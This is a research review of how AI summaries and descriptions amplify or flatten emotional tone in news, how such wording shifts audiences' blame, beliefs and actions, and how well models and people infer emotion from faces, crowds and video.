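*HEAL-Summ* (Fisher, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models can also amplify negative emotions. Three small models wrote weekly summaries of Canadian health news on subjects such as suicide, addiction and vaccines, and software scored the summaries and the original articles for happiness, anger, sadness, surprise and fear. Fear was already prominent in the articles, and all three models raised it. Qwen 2.5 raised it the most and also amplified anger. Phi-3 sometimes softened anger in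 summaries about suicide, and its summaries about vaccines sounded slightly happier than the articles.

The five emotion scores for each text add up to 1, so the fear score can rise only if another falls. The scores show the mix of emotions in a summary but not how strong those emotions are overall. The rise in fear may also come from which details the models kept. A summary that reports a week's overdoses but leaves out a new clinic's opening hours will sound more frightening than the articles it summarizes, even if its wording is plain.

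### The same models can do both

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

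Alessa and colleagues also list the changes by direction. Adding up their figures gives the share of summaries that moved towards neutral and the share that moved away from it:

| Model | News, towards neutral | News, away from neutral | Reviews, towards neutral | Reviews, away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.1% | 11.5% | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.2% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
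| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 9.7% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 15.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% | 2.4% |

When summarizing reviews, every model flattened the emotional tone at least three times as often as it amplified it. The two rates were much closer for news interviews. Most of the amplified news summaries made a neutral interview sound negative, which happened in 7% to 9% of all cases. Less than 1% of the news summaries reversed the tone from positive to negative or from negative to positive.

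Some of these changes may be errors by the model that assigned the labels. It could easily give one label to an interview on the border between neutral and negative, and the other to a faithful summary of it. Such errors would produce changes in both directions, much like those in the news. They would less easily explain why Phi-3-mini turned 21% of all the reviews from positive to neutral.

### Why the results differ

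Models may have a default tone, moderately emotional and rather positive, and shift whatever they rewrite towards it. This would explain most of these findings. Angry tweets and delighted reviews are more emotional than the default and become less so when rewritten, while plain local news is less emotional and becomes more so. If this explanation is right, a model would tend to understate the screams in the protest clip and overstate the feelings of a man who stands silently in front of a collapsed house. The explanation doesn't fit health news, which was already fearful and became more so in the summaries.

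*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of a default tone. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the first drafts and the expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

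The students' revisions usually changed the frequency of words for any given emotion by less than 5%. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, which helps explain why measurements of tone disagree. If a model adds one positive word and one equally strong negative word to a text, a score that subtracts negative from positive stays the same, while a count of emotional words rises by two. VADER's overall score is closer to the first kind of measure, and LIWC's emotion count is the second kind.

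Neutrality can also mean not taking a side, which has little to do with emotional vocabulary. In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model. Among those who had it write much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

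Shortening a text can also make it look more emotional. Suppose a 600-word article contains 12 emotional words (2%) and a 60-word summary keeps three of them (5%). A tool that measures the density of emotional words would show amplification, even though the summary dropped nine of them and added none. Rewriting at full length, as in the Milwaukee study, largely avoids this problem.

Word counts can also miss important changes. One student's essay mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber." GPT-5 mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber." A word count would probably rate the new phrase at least as negative as the old one, because "fatal" and "collision" are both negative. But the new phrase omits the woman and the suggestion that the car killed her. A sentiment score could just as easily miss the similar change from "a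 police officer pushes a woman" to "a woman falls after contact with a police officer."

Tone also depends on the model. Among the health summaries, Qwen's were the most emotional and Phi's the least, although both are small models from the same year. Rodrigues and colleagues found GPT-4o more neutral than Llama. Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old, and developers can change a model's tone with each release, so the particular percentages may go out of date quickly, though the problems with measuring tone will last longer.

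### Judgements that the source did not make

Sentiment scores don't show whether an answer has taken a side, but journalists can check by comparing the answer with their own reporting, as public broadcasters have done in two large tests.

In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which its journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. In an answer about the Middle East citing the BBC, Perplexity wrote that Iran had initially shown "restraint" and called Israel's actions "aggressive". The BBC's reporting had used neither word. Reviewers also objected to Copilot's unexplained use of "worrying".

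The slant in the Perplexity answer would be hard to detect with a sentiment score. "Restraint" is mildly positive and "aggressive" is negative, so the two partly cancel out and the answer could look balanced. A reader who knows the conflict would see at once that the words praise one side and criticise the other. Attributing these judgements would have solved the problem if somebody had made them. As written, they appear to have the BBC's authority.

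"Worrying" is a slightly different fault, because it tells readers how to feel without saying who is worried or why.

The BBC and EBU guide is based on the larger test, which was published in October 2025 and covered the same four assistants. Journalists found significant editorialisation in 141 of 2,221 responses, or 6%. Gemini's rate was 11%. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 5%.

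The 6% rate is much lower than the 22% of summaries whose sentiment changed in Alessa and colleagues' study, but the figures measure different faults. The journalists counted only serious cases in which an answer added a judgement. A neutral summary of a grim interview would change the sentiment without adding a judgement. Since the guide has no entry for flattened emotion, the results can't show whether assistants more often add feeling or remove it.

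The 6% figure is still some of the most useful evidence available, because the people who checked the answers knew the original reporting and the public was using these tools for news. Most of the other researchers gave models a single text and an instruction, whereas a news assistant has to find its sources and combine them. In doing so, it can pick up an evaluative word from an article with a stronger slant and may then attribute that word to a different article.

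### Does preference training make summaries neutral?

If models share a default tone, preference training could be the cause, since it rewards the kind of answer raters choose. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that this training flattens the emotional tone of summaries, and they attribute the effect to one part of the training.

They used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which had first learned to summarise Reddit posts and news articles by imitating existing summaries. The model at this stage is called the reference model. In the next stage, a separate reward model, which has learned from people's preferences, gives each new summary a score. Training then adjusts the summariser to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

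reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the reference model)

The second term penalizes the new model for moving away from the reference model. If both models are equally likely to write a given summary, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The average of this logarithm over the new model's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because training for reward alone may produce odd summaries that score well but that people would dislike.

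Krasitskii and colleagues measured emotion by sentiment variance, which is how widely the sentiment scores of the summaries are spread. They treat low variance as a sign of neutrality. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns straight from pairs of better and worse summaries and needs no separate reward model. It has its own β, which likewise controls how closely the new model stays to the reference model. These are their results, with the percentage changes worked out from them:

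| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.210 | – |
| With reward model | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| With reward model | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| With reward model | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The headline claim is that training with a reward model reduces sentiment variance by 30% to 40%. None of the figures for the three settings falls in that range, although they average 40%.

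Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the loss of variance to the KL penalty, which they say suppresses unusual words, including many emotional ones, and so makes neutral words the safe choice. To fix this, they weakened the penalty for emotional words only. A 30% reduction raised variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and a 50% reduction raised it to 0.167. The summaries still overlapped with the human-written ones almost as much as before. The researchers describe this as an 18% to 22% reduction in drift, but by their own figures it restored 42% to 52% of the variance that training had removed, so the fix may have worked better than they claim.

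#### Problems with the explanation

The explanation conflicts with the formula. Suppose the reference model uses the word "terrified" in 1% of its summaries. A new model that does the same incurs no penalty, but one that stops using the word is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The penalty therefore helps preserve whatever emotion the reference model had. A stronger penalty should bring the variance back towards 0.210, but in the table the variance falls to 0.073. DPO shows the same unexpected fall. The variance might dip and then recover at much higher values of β, but in that case the reward would be causing the dip and the penalty would be limiting it.

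The fix's success is also puzzling. Weakening the penalty on emotional words gives the reward model more influence over them. That would restore emotion only if the reward model favoured emotional words, but then it is hard to see why training removed them.

Krasitskii and colleagues also write that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. But their table splits the influence of each part of the training into positive and negative shares that add up to 1, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own influence. The negative share is 58% for the reward model and 75% for clipping, which limits the size of each training step. These numbers don't show how much of the total each part caused. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), the team's paper from two months earlier, estimates the penalty's share of the total at 62%.

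The results for different languages have a similar problem. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that training suppresses emotion more in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. But in their August paper, English summaries have the lowest variance of all eight languages (0.121, compared with 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian), which makes them the most neutral by the paper's own definition. Finnish and Hungarian could still have lost more variance if they started much higher, but the table doesn't include starting values.

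The earlier paper does include starting values, which support the claim. Variance falls from 0.72 in the source texts to 0.54 in the summaries for English (25%), and from 0.64 to 0.40 for Hungarian (38%). But Hungarian ends with the lowest variance in this paper and has the second highest in the August paper. Because the paper compares summaries with full source texts, some of the drop may come from shortening the texts and not from preference training. The team also used machine translation to make the versions in other languages, which could have dulled the emotion.

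No single reading of the August figures makes all the tables agree. If the numbers measured how much emotion the summaries lost, the language table would support the conclusion of Krasitskii and colleagues that Arabic, Hungarian and Finnish are the worst affected. That reading would also explain why, in another table, summaries that reword the source score higher than those that copy sentences from it. But in the table of penalty strengths, it would mean that a stronger penalty reduced the loss and that the reference model lost the most emotion.

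#### What survives

The finding that summaries became emotionally flatter is the best supported, because it doesn't depend on sentiment variance alone. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries, and their average rating for emotional expression fell from 3.4 for the reference model to 2.1 after preference training, then rose to 2.9 with the fix. The raters agreed reasonably well. Separately, the measured distance in sentiment between summaries and their sources rose from 0.082 to 0.145 after training, and fell to 0.112 or lower with the fix. This is decent evidence that preference training flattened the emotional tone of these two small models' summaries and that the fix helped. It doesn't establish that the KL penalty was responsible, and large commercial models may behave differently.

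Krasitskii and colleagues also suggest that neutral wording is a compromise between raters with different tastes, and this cause fits the formula better. Suppose that, of three summaries of the protest clip, 40% of raters prefer one that condemns the officer, 40% prefer one that condemns the woman, and 20% prefer a plain one. If raters compare the plain summary with the one that condemns the officer, those who side with the officer also choose the plain one, so it wins by 60% to 40%. It beats the summary that condemns the woman by the same margin. A reward model would learn to score the plain summary highest, although only a fifth of the raters liked it best.

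Disagreement between raters would be a reasonable ground for a model to leave out "brutal", but a much worse one for leaving out the screams, which both sides can hear. If this disagreement is the main cause, training should flatten the tone of summaries about disputed protests more than those about funerals, where raters have no sides to take. If summaries of funerals are just as flat, raters may prefer a restrained style, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the training. Researchers could test these explanations by using a reward model to score pairs of summaries that contain the same facts and differ only in tone.

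### From text to footage

When the source is text, a researcher can score it and its summary with the same tool, such as VADER or LIWC. These tools score words, so they cannot measure a scream or a shaking hand in a video until somebody describes it. Comparing the summary with a transcript does not solve the problem, because the transcript may already have left out the emotion.

Models may also have a default tone when they describe images, since Be My AI's closing remarks about mood fit the rather positive tone that researchers found in AI news articles. But those remarks don't show how often models change the tone of a picture.

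Models that caption video tend to miss sound effects, so the emotion in a scream can be lost before the model starts to write. A developer who read "bystanders react" in the summary might blame preference training and try to make the model's style more expressive. But if the model had missed the scream, the new version would have to invent the emotion, and it might write that the crowd cheered.

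## How emotional wording changes what audiences believe and do

Whether a model writes "a brutal officer" or "a police officer" makes little difference if wording hardly affects audiences. Researchers have looked for effects on what people click and share, what they feel and believe, whom they blame, what they do and how distressed they become. The effects differ a good deal in size, so we can't infer much about blame from a result about clicks.

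Many of the experiments also change more than tone. If readers blame the officer more after reading "pushes" instead of "contact", they may be responding to the added fact that he did something to the woman. "Brutal" adds hardly any facts, so its effect is closer to that of tone alone.

### Clicks and shares

The best evidence on attention comes from Upworthy, a website known for emotional headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which visitors had seen some 370 million times in total. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

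The 2.3% is a relative increase. If 1,000 out of 100,000 visitors would have clicked on a headline, one more negative word would bring in about 23 more. That matters to a large publisher, but it is a weak influence on any one reader. Sad headlines attracted clicks, fearful ones slightly put readers off, and anger had no clear effect, so "terror" might not have drawn extra readers to the charged version of the protest clip. Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so the more negative headlines may also have differed in other ways.

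The evidence that emotional wording increases sharing is weaker. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues counted words that were both moral and emotional, such as "hate", in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. But the study was observational, so it can't show that the words caused the retweets. People who write angry tweets may have followers who retweet a lot, and a shocking event may lead to both grim wording and more retweets.

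Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tested the finding that tweets with more moral-emotional words get more retweets. They built a deliberately absurd model that predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and it did about as well as the model based on moral-emotional words. Brady and Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis, which again found an association, but a smaller one, with each moral-emotional word linked to a little over 10% more retweets. The association is probably real, but these data don't establish that the words caused the sharing.

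The effects of emotional wording on attention matter most where AI writes headlines or social media posts, because someone who asks an assistant what happens in a clip is already paying attention.

### When AI rewrites the news

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, tested tone more directly. They had AI models rewrite an article about FEMA, the American disaster agency, in four versions. These combined neutral or extreme sentiment with balanced or one-sided framing, where one-sided meant leaving out opposing views. Forty-five Americans read each version without knowing that AI had altered it, and 45 others read the original. These were some of their average ratings:

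| Rating | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Extreme, balanced | Extreme, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust (1–5) | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Surprise (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Bias (1–7) | 5.00 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 5.42 |

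Extreme wording made readers feel somewhat worse. Which version they read accounted for about 6% of the variation in disgust and surprise, and 4% of the variation in anxiety. Both extreme versions produced significantly more disgust than the original article, and the extreme one-sided version also produced more anxiety. Anger also rose, but not significantly.

Readers trusted all five versions of the article almost equally. Perceived bias differed slightly overall (p = 0.046), but no two versions differed reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The results don't support the claims in the paper's abstract that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness and that telling readers about the AI raised it. Sentiment had no reliable effect on trust, and ratings fell by about a quarter of a point after the disclosure. Readers had also seen the original article by then, so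 the disclosure may not have caused the fall.

The participants may not have read very carefully. They rated the one-sided versions as no more one-sided than the balanced ones. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments as unusable, some because AI had clearly written them, but kept those people's ratings. Careless answers tend to hide real differences, so attentive readers might react more strongly than these participants did. The study also used a single article about disaster funding, so its results are a poor guide to how people react to footage of someone being hurt.

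*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect on shopping decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They chose to buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review, and they would pay 4.5% more for it after reading a summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

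The researchers chose summaries that had wrongly turned a negative or neutral review positive, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary summaries, most of which keep the sentiment of their source. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because a summary that makes a bad review sound good has probably dropped some of the complaints, and a buyer who never learns that the headset broke has less reason to avoid it. The closest equivalent for the protest clip would be a summary that described a lively march and left out the push.

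### Do emotional appeals make AI persuasive?

Large experiments on political persuasion suggest that facts change opinions more than emotional appeals do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They varied the models' instructions and measured how far each set moved people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

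Two approaches that draw more on feeling did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Across approaches, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

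None of this evidence isolates the effect of emotional words, since a moral appeal can be calm. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also concerns models trying to change minds over several turns, while a description of footage is usually a single text not meant to persuade. But the team also tested single 200-word messages. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two other studies in which emotionally framed AI messages appeared less persuasive than logical ones.

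A later study came closer to testing tone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group, although it used fewer intensifying words. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

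The number of claims mattered far more, accounting for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between 13 groups of conversations. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

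Mentioning the two hands, the fall and the screams may therefore do more to turn a reader against the officer than the word "brutal" would. An invented detail, such as a claim that the woman was carrying a child, could have an even stronger effect, and readers would have little chance of recognizing it as false.

#### From opinion to action

Facts had less of an advantage when the aim was to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI model. They compared eight strategies, including arousing emotion. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it the most, by 23.7 points. The emotional strategy raised signing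 by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it worked, but no better than helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points).

The conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who did not yet support the petition, but the added signatures came mainly from people who already did. A charged description of the protest clip might similarly do little to change the mind of the officer's brother, yet prompt the woman's brother to join the next march. A survey that asked only for opinions could easily miss that effect. But signing a petition takes little effort, and people may need much more than a moving description to do anything harder.

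Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the contest, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single description of one clip probably has an even smaller lasting effect. These results may not apply to people who get their news from an assistant every day, since nobody in these experiments was exposed for that long.

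### Coverage that stresses disorder

Experiments on protest coverage usually vary the whole report, including pictures and interviews. In *Framing effects of television news coverage of social protest*, McLeod and Detenber (1999) showed each of 212 people one of three television stories about an anarchist protest, which differed in how strongly they supported the existing order. People who saw the story that supported it most were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police, and less inclined to defend the protesters' right to express themselves. They also thought the protest had less public support.

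Pictures can have a similar influence. In an experiment by Arpan and colleagues (2006), people judged protests and protesters more harshly when the photographs beside a news story showed more conflict. If an AI system works from a few still frames, and most of them come from the two seconds around the push, it could make 40 seconds of chanting sound like a violent clash without using any loaded words.

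Stressing disorder can change opinions without changing what people believe happened. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed each of 222 students one of two television reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more tolerant of the rally. Both groups had learned much the same facts, and they seemed to differ mainly because they gave different weight to public order.

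This influence is weaker when people hear both sides. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) found that people who received the free-speech and public-order arguments together tended to rely on their existing values. A summary of the protest clip that mentions both the peaceful chanting and the push should therefore sway readers less than a summary that mentions only one. Most of these studies used a single report about an unfamiliar group and asked for opinions immediately afterwards, so they probably overstate how much one story affects people who already have views about a protest.

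### Sentences that hide who did it

Calm wording can also change whom people blame. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, studied American television news about police killings from 2013 to 2019. Broadcasters often used sentences that obscured the officer's role, and did so more for killings by police than for killings by civilians. Such sentences take several forms:

- a passive with nobody named: "a man was shot";
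- a verb that needs no second person: "a man died";
- a noun in place of the act: "an officer-involved shooting".

The researchers then gave about 2,400 people online different versions of a story about a police killing. Readers of the versions that obscured the officer's role were less likely to hold him morally responsible or to want him punished. This wording had a larger effect when the story did not say that the dead man was armed. In the real broadcasts, obscuring wording was also more common when the victim was unarmed or when there was video, the cases in which it could reduce blame most.

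Wording like "officer-involved shooting" shifted judgement in the officer's favour, even though it does not sound emotional and would probably pass a check for loaded language. "Contact with a police officer" might do the same in a description of the protest clip.

Readers are partly right to be slower to blame the officer when they read "A man died in an officer-involved shooting", because the sentence doesn't establish that the officer fired the fatal shot. The writer is at fault if they know he did and don't say so. The passive voice itself is less of a problem, since "the woman was pushed by a police officer" still identifies who pushed her.

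The form of the verb can affect blame even when readers know who was involved. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) described a restaurant fire that began when a diner knocked over a candle. Some people read that she had toppled the candle, and others that the candle had toppled. Those who read that she had toppled it thought she should pay 36% more towards the damage than the others did.

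Fausey and Boroditsky asked people about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "tore the costume" wanted him to pay about 53% more in fines than people who read that "the costume ripped", and the difference held even among those who also watched the video. Someone who reads an AI description of a protest and then watches the clip might therefore still judge an officer partly by the verb in the description.

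A verb can also change how violent an event seems. In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. When the question used the verb "smashed", the average estimate was about 41 miles per hour, compared with 34 for "hit" and about 32 for "contacted". Only nine students answered each version, so the exact figures are rough. In a second experiment with 150 students, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those asked about cars that "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 14% of those asked about cars that "hit".

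"Contacted" produced the lowest speed estimates because it suggests a gentle impact. The students could not tell which verb was accurate, but a describer with good footage often can.

AI summaries of history can also influence opinion without obvious slant, and checking each sentence for truth would not catch this. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports that such summaries shifted readers' social and political views even when the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

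### Giving to one person or to many

Charities often tell the story of a single victim because people are thought to give more to someone they can picture. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about food shortages gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. This suggested that adding statistics to a victim's story could reduce donations.

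Later research has made the effect look much smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman re-analysed that evidence and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated parts of the Rokia experiment with 1,004 people and found no effect. Unlike in the original, the donations were hypothetical, and people may respond differently when they have cash in front of them. Feldman's group also failed to reproduce Kogut and Ritov's finding that people would give more for one named child than for eight.

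These results weaken the worry that a single filmed victim will always draw help away from thousands of unfilmed ones, and the claim that audiences need a personal story before they will care. Neither can be assumed for every audience. The original studies also combined a name, a photograph and a short biography, so they could not isolate the effect of emotional wording.

A concrete account of what a gift achieves may work better. In another part of the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI model with professional canvassers, again raising money for Save the Children. They told the model to explain what donations accomplish in practice. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised giving by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Donors also rated the model higher for arousing emotion, although it had been told to provide facts. When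 the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Distress

People who follow a violent event closely in the news often report severe stress, but it is hard to tell how much of it the coverage causes. For *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014), Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the 2013 attack. People who had taken in six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the attack reported more symptoms of acute stress than those who had been at or near it.

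The study is correlational. The researchers controlled for earlier mental health and other differences, but people who were already frightened may have watched more. Later work by the same group partly supports that explanation. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019) followed more than 4,000 people for three years and found a cycle in which people who saw more coverage of one attack tended to worry more afterward, and those who worried more tended to see more coverage of the next.

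Limited experimental evidence suggests that bad news lowers mood. Johnston and Davey (1997) showed 30 people a 14-minute television bulletin made up of positive, neutral or negative items. Those who saw the negative bulletin felt sadder and more anxious, and afterwards dwelt more on their own worries. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, and the bulletins differed in content as well as tone.

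None of these researchers tested whether different words for the same event would have reduced the distress. Six hours of television also includes repeated pictures and sound, which a written summary lacks. It seems likely that "a gunman shoots a man dead" is easier to bear than a more graphic sentence, but this is not known. Content warnings do not appear to help. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet found that they made people more anxious beforehand without making the material less upsetting.

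Many readers would accept softer wording to make news less distressing. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants about an opt-in AI feature that summarizes distressing news in less upsetting language while keeping the facts. About 29% were comfortable with it, 34% were comfortable only if the summary carried a label, 25% wanted human oversight, and 9% rejected it. Some participants seem to have answered carelessly, so the exact shares deserve little weight. In one of the more thoughtful comments, a participant asked for a person to check that "nothing serious gets sanitized".

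### How the effects compare

The largest effects come from changing what readers learn. A summary that turned a bad review into a good one raised purchases by 32 percentage points, and verbs that made clear who had acted raised penalties by a third to a half. A few minutes of factual argument moved political opinions by about 10 points, though most of that shift disappeared within months.

Stronger language on its own has smaller effects. It raised disgust and anxiety by less than one point on a five-point scale, left trust almost unchanged, and added a few clicks per hundred. Its effects on sharing and giving are uncertain, and its effect on lasting distress is almost unknown.

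Adding "brutal" to a sentence that already reports the push would therefore probably affect a single reader of the protest clip's description less than replacing "pushes" with "contact". None of these experiments compared the two changes on the same footage, which would be a simple and useful test. Repetition could also change the comparison, because a slight slant in wording that people read every day may have a cumulative effect that no one-off experiment can measure.

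## Whether AI can tell what people in footage feel

Some statements about emotion in footage are much easier for a model to get right than others. "People near the woman scream" describes behaviour that anyone can check against the protest clip. "A bystander is terrified" infers a feeling, which the recording doesn't contain. "The crowd is furious" judges the mood of dozens of people, most of whom the camera barely shows.

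People find the last two difficult as well. That matters for AI because researchers use human labels both to train models and to score them.

### What a face reveals

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common belief that faces show what people feel. They asked whether people who feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise make the expected face, such as a scowl when angry. One meta-analysis they cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. An earlier version of the analysis found that people made the expected face more often than chance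 for every emotion tested except fear, which is probably the emotion a describer of the protest clip most needs to identify.

Inferring a feeling from a face is also risky. People scowl when they are confused or concentrating. In one study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match gave the kind of smile psychologists associate with real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with somebody at the time.

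These results concern facial movements, mostly in laboratories, where whatever provoked the emotion was probably milder than seeing a police officer push a woman onto a road. A describer of the protest clip can also use the screams, the shouted words and the push. So the review is a strong argument against reading a feeling from a face alone, but a weaker one against inferring fear from the whole clip.

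Some researchers are more optimistic about reading emotion from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Their facial movements were a very accurate predictor of the average feeling each video produced. But individuals varied a lot, and an average over many viewers is little help in judging what one man in front of a collapsed house feels.

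Context changes how people read a face, too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency, and viewers judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario. A news caption could influence an AI's description in the same way, which is useful if the caption is accurate.

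### Judging the mood of a crowd

People tend to think a crowd is more emotional than it is. In *The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect*, Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues (2021) showed 50 students sets of one to twelve faces for a second. Each set showed the same man with different degrees of either anger or happiness, and the students then adjusted a single face to match the average. Their estimates were 2.87 points too high on a 50-point scale. The error grew with the number of faces and was slightly larger for anger. It persisted in a second experiment with longer viewing times, and eye-tracking in a third suggested that it occurs because people look more at the most emotional faces.

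*Angry Crowd Bias in the News* (McDonagh, Bonagura and colleagues, 2025) used 1,972 pictures from seven news sources, which are closer to a protest than twelve copies of one man's face. Before the participants saw the pictures, other people rated them in vertical slices to give a baseline for each whole picture. Participants overestimated anger more in crowds than in individuals, but there was no such effect for happy crowds.

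If the same is true of video, a few screaming faces could lead a describer to call a mostly calm march furious. The researchers tested only people, but a model that learns from people's ratings of crowds could pick up the same exaggeration. Counting may be safer, because Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls (2025) note in *Stay calm in crowds* that the effect has not appeared consistently when people estimate other features of a crowd, such as the number of faces. "At least five people scream" is also easier to correct than "the crowd is furious".

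### How well models do

Models have done poorly when tested on naming emotions. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models 6,500 short video clips and a list of possible answers for each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. However, Gemini did not have the soundtrack, and Audio-Reasoner, which scored 38.1%, had only the sound, so each lacked evidence that a complete description would use.

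*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports higher scores on a different task: 55.6% from video, 54.8% from text and 47.2% from audio. Combining text with video worked better than using either alone. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, but both are low enough that a model could easily mistake fear for excitement.

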